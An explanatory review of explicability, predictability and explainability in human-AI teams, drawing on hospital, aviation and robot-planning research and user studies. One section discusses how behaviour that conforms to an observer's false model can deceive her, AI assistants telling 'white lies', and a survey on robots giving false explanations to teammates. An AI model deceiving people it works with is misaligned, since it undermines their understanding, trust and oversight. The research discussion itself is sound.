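# Explicability and predictability in human-AI teams, and how they differ from explainability

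## People supervising AI systems: the background

An AI system can be explicable, predictable or explainable to the people who work with it. It is explicable when its behaviour matches what they expect, predictable when they can tell beforehand what it will do or whether it will be right, and explainable when it is possible to give understandable reasons for its outputs. The terms are easy to confuse, but a system can have any one of these properties without the others. All three matter when a person has to decide whether to accept what a machine recommends or does, as some doctors, judges, pilots and drivers now do.

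*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case inspired by real hospital prediction tools. A doctor is discharging patients, some of whom will be readmitted within a month. A supportive programme after discharge makes readmission less likely, but it is expensive, so she has to choose whom to enrol. An AI system predicts whether each patient will be readmitted, and 95% of its predictions are right. A prediction of readmission is in effect a recommendation to enrol the patient, which the doctor can accept or override.

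Suppose a system forecasts that a fifty-year-old man will be readmitted to hospital, but the person supervising it thinks he has recovered well. Explicability concerns whether the forecast matches what she expected of the system. Predictability concerns whether she could have foreseen the forecast if someone had described the patient to her an hour earlier. Explainability concerns whether she can find out why the system made it.

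A forecast can be explicable, predictable or explained without being all three. With a borderline patient, the doctor might find either forecast reasonable, so whichever one appears is explicable to her even though she could not have predicted it. After some months she may know that the system forecasts readmission for nearly everyone with heart failure and still have no idea why. The software may list the laboratory values that weighed most in the forecast for the fifty-year-old man, yet leave her as surprised as before and no better able to tell which of tomorrow's forecasts will be wrong.

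The questions also differ in timing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research, treats explanation as an account of the logic or factors behind something the system has already produced. Predictability covers the system's planned actions, their likely outcomes and its ability to handle future situations. The doctor can read an explanation of the forecast before she decides, but a pilot with seconds to act mostly has to do without one.

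### Advice, supervision and joint work

The doctor's arrangement is the simplest way for people and AI systems to work together. Bansal and colleagues call it AI-advised human decision making and describe it as a repeating cycle. For each case *x*, the system recommends an action *h(x)*, which may be wrong. The person then makes a decision *u*, and the world returns a reward *r*, which depends on her decision, on the action that would have been best, and on penalties for things such as the time she spent. The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all the cases. Nothing happens to the patient until the doctor has decided, and she learns from the rewards when the system tends to be right. In a real hospital she learns less from them than the scheme suggests, because a patient who joins the programme and stays well might have stayed well without it.

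In supervisory control, people assign tasks to a machine and then monitor how it performs them, as a crew does with an autopilot or a driver with a partly automated car. The system acts unless somebody stops it, so failing to notice an action has the same effect as approving it. Finding out afterwards that an action was wrong is little help, so the supervisor needs to know what the system is about to do while there is still time to step in.

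In some work, each party's actions depend on the other's over a sustained period, and neither party only advises or watches. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) call this "joint activity" in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people. One of their examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The person needs the dog to get about safely, but once they set off together, the person has a new need, to control where the dog leads. In joint activity, each party has to predict what the other will do, because each plans its next move around the other's.

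Real jobs mix these arrangements. A driver who supervises her car's steering on a motorway may also be taking route advice from the car, and what she needs to predict differs between the two roles.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

After a year with the forecasts, the doctor in the example has concluded that she can rely on them for elderly patients. That conclusion is part of her mental model, her idea of what the system does and when it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents the simplest version as a function *m* that assigns "true" to each case she thinks the system will get right and "false" to the rest. A good mental model follows the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

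A doctor can predict an AI system's failures only from what she knows about the patient, and the system works from different information. She may know that he does not take his tablets, which his electronic record omits, while the system may have test results from this morning that she has not read. A failure that follows a clear rule in the system's data can therefore look random to her. Doctors seem to want help understanding the system in general. For *Hello AI* (2019), a study of what medical experts want to know when they are first introduced to a diagnostic assistant, researchers interviewed 21 pathologists, who asked for far more than the reasoning behind individual outputs.

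Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving the automation switched on. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, so many other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. The doctor may trust the forecasts but ignore them on a night when opening the program takes longer than deciding for herself. She may also doubt them but accept them anyway because she has forty patients to discharge.

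Not all researchers define trust as an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition is the other one that researchers cite most, define it as an intention to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Bansal and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the act of accepting a recommendation, which Lee and See call reliance. These differences matter because a questionnaire measures the attitude and a log of accepted recommendations measures the behaviour, so finding a change in one does not show that the other has changed.

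People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Inappropriate reliance is usually called misuse, and rejecting a capable system is called disuse.

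Overriding a system means rejecting its output or taking over from it. The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires automation to allow manual override and leave the user in command, on the grounds that the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. However, being able to override a system is of little help to users who cannot tell when they should.

### Why the team's result is not the system's accuracy

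In this field, a team is the person and the AI system together, judged by the final decision or action. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA on cockpit automation, Woods and Sarter (1998) argued for treating people and automation as a single team because accident reviewers kept blaming one or the other. The reviewers concluded either that the pilots had misused a sound aircraft or that the engineers had automated too much, and in both cases they overlooked the coordination between the pilots and the automation.

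In the doctor's case, the team's accuracy is the share of cases in which she accepts the forecast and it is right, plus the share in which she overrides it and she is right. Suppose the system alone is right in a share *A* of cases and the doctor alone in a share *H*. If she accepts a share *a* of the forecasts, and her choice of which to accept is unrelated to who is right, the team's accuracy is *aA* + (1 − *a*)*H*. This is a weighted average of *A* and *H*, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. The team does better than both only if her overrides fall mainly where the system is wrong and she is right. Bansal and colleagues similarly say that a team will not outperform its members unless each can allow for the other's strengths and weaknesses. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) compares this to tennis, where the top-ranked singles player need not be the best doubles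 partner.

The readmission example also shows that a more accurate system can make the team less accurate. The developer replaces the 95% accurate system with one that is 98% accurate, but the new one errs on elderly patients, the group for whom the doctor has learned to accept the forecasts. In an illustration with invented figures, 400 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old system makes all 50 of its errors among the other 600, whom the doctor judges for herself, and she gets 570 of them right. With the 400 correct forecasts for the elderly, the team is right in 970 cases, or 97%. The new system makes only 20 errors, but they are all among the elderly and the doctor accepts every one, so the team is right in only 950 cases, or 95%.

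The loss comes from the doctor's outdated mental model of the system, not from the system's greater accuracy by itself. Had she known how the new system fails, she could have accepted its forecasts for the younger patients and examined the elderly patients more closely. Even accepting every forecast would have given her 98% accuracy. The figures also assume the worst case, in which every new error falls where she has stopped checking. If the update's errors had fallen among the younger patients instead, the team's result would not have changed, because she was already ignoring the system's forecasts for them.

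### From the cockpit to AI advice

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first encountered these problems in aviation. By 1991, highly automated airliners had been in service for ten years, and accident rates had held steady or declined. But in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, Billings (1991) identified a new class of accident arising from the interaction between crews and their automation. Devices introduced as backups had become the first line of defence. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently skipped a check of the aircraft's configuration before take-off, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. Billings listed predictability and comprehensibility as separate attributes of human-centred automation.

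The aviation magazine HindSight later restated the argument for requiring predictability, applying it to air traffic controllers. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so they must remain in command, which means they must be able to monitor the automation that assists them. They cannot monitor it without some idea of what it should do next, so the automation must be predictable if controllers are to be held responsible.

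Pilots asked questions much like the doctor's. Woods and Sarter collected them from conversations, surveys and incident reports: "What is it doing now?", "What will it do next?" and "Why did it do this?" Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where its descent should have begun, rather than from their displays. By then there might be little time left to recover. Such surprises were most likely when the automation acted without having just been given an instruction, the pilots' mental models had gaps, and the feedback about what the system would do was weak.

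In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued that people who work together must agree to do so, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. An automated agent that joins them must also be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict its human partners. In one of their examples, automation can compensate for the uneven lift caused by ice on a wing so smoothly that the crew notices nothing until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. Klein, Woods and colleagues also noted that an agent may become harder to predict because it adapts to its user, which remains a problem. They based their argument on principles of coordination and on field experience, and did not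 test whether more predictable agents make better teams.

Johnson and colleagues condensed these demands into three that an engineer can design for. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for others to plan around. Directability means that each party can influence what the other does. Johnson and colleagues asked designers to provide enough of each for the work in hand, not as much as possible, since too much information can be as troublesome as too little. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) count these three among the factors that researchers most often cite for the success of human-agent teams.

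For simplicity, *Coactive Design* used "predictability" to mean both matching expectations and what an observer can infer from an action. Researchers in robot planning, who write the programs that choose a robot's sequence of actions, gradually separated these ideas. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) sets out their usage, in which behaviour is legible if it reveals the robot's goal, explicable if it meets the observer's expectations for the task, and predictable if someone who has seen the beginning can correctly foresee the rest. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) found researchers using the terms with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings, and proposed a taxonomy.

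In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, AI safety researchers Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues include predictable behaviour among the properties that affect a system's safety. They also warn that designs nobody can interpret may perform better and carry more risk.

Work on AI advice, the latest of these strands, changed what people needed to predict. An observer can predict the path of a robot crossing a room or an autopilot's next manoeuvre. The readmission forecast is complete as soon as it appears on the doctor's screen, so she needs to predict whether it will be wrong, and for which patients.

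## Explicability: doing what people expect

The word "explicability" has two meanings in work on AI. In AI ethics it is a principle that Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed in 2018, in an ethical framework called AI4People, to go with four principles from bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in its ethics guidelines. The group asked for transparent processes, openness about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people they affect.

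Robot planners use "explicability" as above, for behaviour that the observer expects. Neither meaning implies the other. A hospital could fully explain and answer for forecasts that surprise the doctor every day, and a tool could forecast exactly what she expects even if nobody can explain or answer for it.

The planning sense of explicability depends on two models of the same robot, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. ("Robot" here includes software with no body.) The robot's own model covers its starting state, its goal, the actions it can take, and the effects and cost of each action. The observer's mental model covers the same things as she imagines them. The robot plans from its own model, but the observer forms her expectations from hers, so a sensible plan can look strange to her. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance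 from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated movements. The car's sensing and steering may make this the best way to change lanes, but a passenger who assumes that the car drives as she does will find it reckless.

### Labels, distances and expected plans

The earliest formal definition of explicability comes from *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015). It is the share of a plan's actions to which an observer can attach at least one task, and it does not mention expected plans. The definition is based on the idea that people make sense of a machine's actions by attaching tasks to them, so that a series of arm movements becomes "picking up the cup". In the paper's example, a rover has to put a box into storage and observe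 two locations. It drives to a box and loads it, which the observer labels "collect". It then drives somewhere other than the storage area, which she did not expect, but she can still label the move "observe" because one of the locations is nearby. When the rover turns straight back, she can think of no task it serves and leaves the label blank. A plan with one action in ten left blank scores 0.9.

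A robot can't see these labels directly, so Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical model on labelled plans to predict them, and made the planner favour plans with few blanks. They tested it on a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the robot's most efficient plan sometimes involved extra moves that looked pointless. Thirteen people watched videos of eight problems. They could label 77.8% of the actions in the most efficient plans, which they rated 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility, and 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans, which they rated 9.65. The researchers had picked problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to puzzle people, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

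Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person who can label each action in a plan may not have expected the plan. An example from Zhang and colleagues' own introduction supports the objection. A robot that has to darken a room could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. An observer could easily label breaking the bulbs as "darkening the room", so that plan could get the highest explicability score even though hardly anyone would have expected it.

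Kulkarni and colleagues therefore compared the robot's plan directly with the plan that the observer expects. They used three measures of distance:

- **Action distance** is 1 minus the number of distinct actions that the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each plan has four distinct actions and they have three in common, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
- **Causal-link distance** makes the same calculation for pairs of actions in which one brings about a condition that the next one needs.
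- **State-sequence distance** compares the situation after each step of one plan with the situation after the same step of the other.

Comparing plans requires more than one distance measure. Action distance ignores the order of actions, so it is zero between a plan in which a car signals before changing lanes and one in which it signals afterwards. State-sequence distance captures this difference, which matters to the driver behind.

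Nobody knows how people weigh such differences, so Kulkarni and colleagues estimated it. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulated plans and labeled each action as explicable or not. The researchers then trained a regression model to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances, and the planner used these predictions to search for better plans. Ten people rated the resulting plans higher than the most efficient plans on all 13 new driving problems. In seven of the problems, the explicable plan was less efficient. A second study used a delivery robot, whose most efficient plan could involve carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. The explicable plan took them separately, in extra trips, and people again rated it higher.

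The robot cannot simply carry out the plan the observer expects, because that plan may have a very high cost or be impossible for it. Planners therefore minimize the sum of cost and distance, with a weight that sets how much distance matters. Without the cost term, the result can be absurd. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable but will never achieve its goal.

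Under the strictest definition, a plan is explicable only if it is in the set of plans the observer would expect. Researchers usually take these to be the plans that would be optimal if her mental model were correct. A plan in this set has a distance of zero from the nearest expected plan. Chakraborti and colleagues treat explicability as a matter of degree, with the plans in the set at the top of the scale.

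They also extend the definition to unfinished behaviour. An optimistic observer finds the actions so far explicable if at least one way of finishing would give an expected plan, while a pessimistic observer requires every way of finishing to do so. Each new action can change the judgement. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers expect the first two actions, but the third lowers the score. This complicates the search for explicable plans, because a plan with a low score early on may end up with the highest.

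### The probability of not understanding the system

Under these definitions, the observer has a single mental model of the robot and is certain of it. In practice she may consider several models, and she may also suspect that she does not understand the robot or that it has broken down. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* represents that suspicion as an extra hypothesis, *M*₀, under which the robot behaves as if at random and every possible path has the same small probability. The observer starts with most of her belief on ordinary models of the robot and a little on *M*₀, and she updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as she watches. The explicability of the behaviour is the total probability she then assigns to all the models other than *M*₀.

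Take an observer with only one ordinary model, which she believes with probability 0.95, leaving 0.05 for *M*₀. Suppose there are 100 possible paths, so that *M*₀ gives each of them a probability of 0.01. If the robot takes a path that has probability *L* under the ordinary model, the probability of *M*₀ becomes

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × *L*).

| Probability of the path under the expected model (*L*) | Probability of *M*₀ afterwards | Explicability |
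|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.0005 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.0001 | 84% | 16% |

A path that is equally likely under both hypotheses leaves her beliefs at 5% and 95%. For *M*₀ to become more probable than her model, the path has to be more than 19 times as likely under random behaviour as under her model, because she favoured her model 19 to 1 at the start. An observer who started with more doubt would need less evidence. If she had started with 20% on *M*₀, the path in the last row would have raised that to 96%.

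The older definitions are special cases. Suppose the observer thinks a path's probability is proportional to e^(−β*C*), where *C* is the path's cost and β reflects how reliably she expects the robot to choose low-cost paths. With a moderate β, explicability falls as the path's cost rises above the minimum, which is the distance definition with distance measured by cost. If β is extremely large, only the lowest-cost paths have any appreciable probability, and the score reduces to whether the path is in the expected set. If β is zero, every path is equally likely, which is *M*₀.

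The Bayesian score also leads to predictions that the distance definitions do not make. The paper tests three of them with volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The volunteers looked at pictures of an office robot's path across a grid.

The first prediction was that a path should surprise people more if the robot passed up many better ones. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more routes to the goal, and rated the robot's path on each from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The mean was 8.23 on the map with more routes and 7.59 on the other (*p* = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from only 22 people. The researchers excluded twelve others who gave usable ratings but had not described a straight line as the path they expected. This was reasonable because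 the prediction concerns people who share an expectation, but about a third of the participants did not report the expectation that the researchers had designed the maps around.

The second prediction is that it should not matter whether one hypothesis or several account for the behaviour. One group saw a path that could lead to either the coffee or the mail, and another saw a path that could lead only to the coffee. Their mean surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.22 and 1.87 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.4). With groups of 32 and 31 people, however, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so it gives only weak support to the prediction.

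The third study, which produced the clearest result, tested whether inexplicable behaviour is also illegible, meaning that it hides the robot's goal. Participants knew that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or might have some other task. One group saw the robot take a roundabout path from which it could no longer reach the mail, and 27 of 30 people answered that it was going for neither. Under the usual definition of legibility, which allows only the listed goals, the same path was strong evidence that the robot was going for the coffee. Of the 31 people who saw an explicable path to the coffee, 28 named the goal correctly.

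The result suggests that people keep something like *M*₀ in reserve, but the set-up encouraged them to. The instructions mentioned that there might be other tasks, and the picture included a plant and a rubbish bin to make other goals more plausible. Both groups had these prompts, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups. But no group saw the roundabout path without the prompts, so it is unclear how often people would have thought of another goal by themselves.

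### What people expect and what they want

Explicability is supposed to measure what people expect, but some of the evidence for it comes from asking what a machine ought to do. To build the observer's model for the driving study, Kulkarni and colleagues asked the 20 drivers in a questionnaire how an autonomous car "should" behave, and used the majority answers. All 20 agreed that it should signal before changing lanes. A driver could accept that rule and still expect an experimental car to fail to signal. In the delivery study, an expert wrote the observer's model and penalized carrying a drink beside electronics, since people might see this as risky. Participants gave low marks to the plan that did this, but they may have disapproved of it without being surprised.

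Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish a person's beliefs about the model the system is using from her beliefs about what the task requires of it. They note that most research treats these as the same. They also apply explicability to AI advice. In their scheme, a system that adjusts its recommendations to a person's beliefs about where it makes mistakes is doing the same kind of thing as a robot that chooses an explicable plan.

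When the readmission tool forecasts readmission for a heart-failure patient who has recovered well, the doctor may have learned to expect that forecast and still think it is wrong. Such a forecast is explicable by every definition above. If the developer corrects the fault, the tool will at first become less explicable to her, although she would welcome the change if she knew about it. A high explicability score therefore does not show that a person approves of what the system does, or that she should.

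Her reaction to a mismatch also depends on how much she trusts the system. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that if her trust is low, she may conclude that the system has misunderstood the task, and if it is too high, she may change her own view when she should have kept it. The same surprising forecast could therefore lead one doctor to ignore a good tool and another to doubt her own sound judgement.

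Different observers also expect different things. On two of the eight items in the driving questionnaire, the drivers split 11 to 9. One was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane. Kulkarni and colleagues left both items out of the model because people disagreed about whether the behaviour was explicable. The model therefore represents what most drivers agree about, which is sensible for a car that shares the road with all of them. It may suit a particular person badly, and Chakraborti and colleagues question how useful expectations learned from a crowd are when a system deals with individuals.

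If a robot has only a few regular users, it can keep a separate model of each. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a simple method in which, for each action, the robot stores a list of the actions that a given user expects next. A car in traffic cannot do the same. Its passenger, the driver behind it and a pedestrian at the kerb all see the same manoeuvre, and it may be impossible to do what each of them expects.

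### Whether the need fades with familiarity

People get used to machines, so a robot that keeps doing the same odd thing may stop surprising them. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) account for this in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*. Their example is a robot waiter that has to go around two tables because it cannot fit between them. The customers do not know this and expect it to take the direct route, so the robot has no explicable plan. The owner can create one by putting up barriers that make the longer route look like the obvious choice.

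Barriers cost money once, while odd behaviour surprises customers again and again, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how quickly the surprise wears off. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues multiply it by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each repetition. If the first occurrence has an inexplicability score of *I*, the total over *T* occurrences is

*I* × (1 − γ^*T*) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, ten occurrences count as much as about 6.5 first-time surprises, and no number of repetitions can count for more than 10. In a worked example with this value, Sreedharan and colleagues find that barriers are not worth adding if the robot serves a customer once, but are if it may serve each customer up to ten times, because the surprises add up even though each is smaller than the one before.

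*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* assumes that surprise fades much faster. If the robot's next action is not on the list of actions the user expects, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so the same action never counts as surprising twice. Experiments, rather than the restaurant calculation, are needed to find out how fast surprise really fades. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues introduce the discount as an intuition and do not measure it.

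The discount also covers two different changes in the observer that reduce her surprise equally. A regular customer may have worked out that the robot cannot fit between the tables, so her mental model is now correct and she could predict what it would do in a similar room. Or she may have stopped paying attention to its odd route while still believing that it could go straight, in which case she understands the robot no better than before.

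### Conforming to a false picture

If a robot always does what a mistaken observer expects, it gives her no reason to correct her mistake. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges this problem. Explicable planning is most useful when the observer has not considered the robot's true model and the robot cannot tell her about it. Each action that meets her expectations then strengthens her belief in a wrong model. The paper measures deception by how little probability the observer gives to the true model. She gives it none in this case, so explicable behaviour scores as highly deceptive.

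The paper replies that such behaviour can be seen as a white lie, told without malice to make the interaction easier. This is a fair answer to an accusation of bad faith, but a false belief can harm the person who holds it whatever the designer intended. Suppose that the autonomous car always changes lanes gently because its passenger expects it to. She may go on thinking that it drives much as she does, and not know that in an emergency it will swerve faster than any human driver could. If she knows that the car drives gently for her comfort, however, she is no more deceived than she would be by a considerate taxi driver. Whether such behaviour deceives people therefore depends largely on whether they know that the system is adapting to them.

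The paper also suggests restricting the robot to plans that are optimal in its own model and having it choose the one closest to what the observer expects. The robot would then never do anything without a reason of its own, and at worst it would lie by omission. But this would rule out many of the plans that people in the user studies preferred. The explicable plan was suboptimal in seven of the 13 driving problems, as were the delivery robot's explicable plans whenever there was a drink to carry. The restriction also wouldn't correct the observer's false belief, since the observer would still see only the behaviour that best fits it.

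The alternative is to tell the observer about the robot so that her expectations change. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats expected behaviour and explanation as complementary ways to bring the robot's model and the user's expectations closer together, and takes a close match as a sign that the user understands the robot. That inference is safe if the match comes from a correct explanation, but if it comes from the robot adapting its behaviour, the user may understand the robot no better than before. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues point out, however, that explanation takes up attention, which people may not be able to spare during a critical mission, and that sometimes there is no channel for explaining.

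A system that models people's beliefs to meet their expectations could also use that model to deceive them. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to make her eat more healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati studied what people think of such behaviour in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018). They asked 147 people to imagine a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, one member takes an odd route because rubble blocks several passages. Listing them all would take too long, so that member gives a simple but false explanation: that a particular door is blocked.

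Opinion was divided in every scenario, with most participants clearly for or against misleading a teammate. They gave almost the same answers whether a human or a robot was misleading a human, but were more tolerant when the one being misled was a robot. Support for the false explanation fell once participants learned that the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. The survey used hypothetical cases of deliberate falsehood and manipulation, which are more serious than driving gently to suit a passenger. Participants also judged the deception only as the person carrying it out or as an onlooker, never as the person being deceived.

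## Predictability: being able to tell what comes next

An action is predictable if an observer can correctly name it before it happens, based on what they have seen so far and what they know about the task. A passenger in an autonomous car may find its driving explicable, in that nothing about it seems odd, and still be unable to predict which way it will turn at the next junction. Predicting whether a system's output will be right is a different skill, because it depends on knowing the system's errors.

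Zhang and colleagues, who measured explicability by having observers label a robot's actions with tasks, used labels for predictability too: the observer has to name both the current task and the next one. Later definitions use the actions themselves. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, consider a robot that starts in a situation *S* and carries out *n* actions to reach a goal *G*, which the observer knows. Once she has seen the first *t* actions, the predictability of the plan is

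*P*(*a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₙ | *S*, *G*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ),

the probability that she correctly infers everything the robot has still to do.

To calculate this, Fisac and colleagues assume that the observer follows the cost-based rule described earlier, giving each way of finishing a weight of e^(−β*C*) that falls as its cost *C* rises. The plan's predictability is the weight of the robot's actual way of finishing divided by the total weight of all possible ways.

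Suppose that β is 1 and that after one possible first move the robot can finish by routes of length 10, 10.5 or 13. If it takes the shortest, the observer has a 60% chance of foreseeing the route. A different first move leaves routes of length 11, 14 and 15, and her chance rises to 94%, even though the best remaining route is longer. The chance depends on how much shorter the best route is than the others. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a simpler score, which rises as the number of possible completions falls. It would be the same for both first moves, since each leaves three routes.

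These formulas assume an observer with a single mental model of the robot. If she is considering several models, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* averages the probability over them, weighting each model by how likely she thinks it is.

### Choosing a first move that gives away the rest

A robot can choose early actions that make its later ones obvious. Fisac and colleagues call a plan *t*-predictable if an observer can infer the rest of it from the first *t* actions. Their planner searches for the plan that scores highest on the formula above. It may change the end of the plan as well as the beginning, since some endings are easier to predict than others.

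In one layout, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, the route is longer, but after that first move most people can work out that it will go on to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

To test the planner, the researchers showed 200 people three simulated robots. One took the shortest route, one planned for an observer who had seen one target visited, and one planned for an observer who had seen two. Each participant watched the robots visit zero, one or two targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected. The formula's predictions correlated closely with how often people were right (*r* = 0.87). People predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of visits they saw, though after two visits the difference between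 the robots that planned for one and two visits was not statistically significant. The researchers chose layouts where planning for predictability should help most, so the gains would be smaller on an average layout.

No route was the most predictable at every stage. People who had to guess the whole route in advance did best with the shortest-route robot, which they also preferred. The robot that planned for two visits could make two strange moves before its plan became clear. Many people disliked it even when they had seen both moves and could predict the rest. One participant who had seen fewer moves wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

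A second experiment tested whether better predictions helped people do a job. Fourteen participants worked with an autonomous robot that drove to five circles projected on the floor. Each participant steered a small remote-controlled robot and had to reach the third, fourth and fifth circles before the autonomous robot did, so guessing the order wrong could make them fail the trial. They succeeded more often when the autonomous robot planned for an observer who had seen its first move than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot that planned for an observer. The sample is small, but the layouts did not favour the predictable robot, since they included some where people online had done better with the shortest route.

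### Why explicable plans can be unpredictable, and the reverse

Chakraborti and colleagues use a robot on a grid of squares to show that explicability and predictability are independent. The robot can't move backwards. The observer knows its goal and expects it to take one of the shortest routes.

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. In one case, the robot can take any of several equally short routes, and all of them are fully explicable because the observer finds each one reasonable. But if the first move leaves two equally good ways to finish, she can only guess between them, and she will be right half the time. Another first move leaves only one way to finish, so she can predict the rest of the plan.

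In the other case, a straight path leads to the goal, but the robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall, so it goes another way. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so she finds the detour odd. But after the robot's first odd move, she can see how it must continue. The plan is inexplicable as a whole but predictable from that point on.

An exception arises before the robot has done anything, when a predictable plan must also be explicable because the observer can predict it only from her expectations. For example, an observer who has watched the robot make the same detour every day can predict it from the start, but by then she also expects it.

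A robot's behaviour can also be explicable but unpredictable when the robot explains itself during a task. For example, it may stop to announce that a corridor is blocked and then take a longer route. Nobody could have predicted the announcement, but it makes the whole of the robot's behaviour explicable.

Familiarity may make a robot's quirks less surprising, but Chakraborti and colleagues expect that people will still need it to behave predictably. Even someone with a perfect mental model of the robot may not know which of two equally good routes it will take, and she needs to know this to keep out of its way.

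### When people need to know the goal

The formula for predictability takes the goal as known, but the observer often has to infer it from what the robot does. Behaviour is legible if it makes that inference easy, meaning that *P*(*G* | *S*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ), the probability of the true goal given the actions so far, is high. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot helping to cook dinner. When it picks up a knife, legible behaviour lets its owner infer that it is going to slice the vegetables, while predictable behaviour lets her anticipate the order in which it will slice them.

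Making a movement more legible can make it less predictable. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, derived this conflict from a mathematical model and confirmed it in experiments. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two cups standing close together. Someone who knows the target will expect the arm to reach straight for it. The direct paths to the two cups are almost the same at first, so an observer who doesn't know the target will be unsure until late in the movement. If the arm swings out to the right, she can tell sooner, but the path is no longer the one she would have expected for that cup.

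Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested which kind of movement is better for joint work. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant gathered the ingredients that went with that colour, so a participant who recognized the cup early could start early. Each person worked with three versions of the robot:

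- **Functional** motion reached the cup without hitting anything, often by a twisting path.
- **Predictable** motion took an efficient, direct path.
- **Legible** motion exaggerated the direction of the intended cup.

The robot took the same time to reach the cup with functional, predictable and legible motion. The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. In the test order, where the cups stood close together, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. It was longest with functional motion. When the cups were far apart, legible motion gave no advantage over predictable motion, because the direct path was already clear enough.

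The effect on the whole task was weaker. Participants finished the order slightly sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). On video, some recognized the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version. The poor result for functional motion is partly due to the study's design, because Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one.

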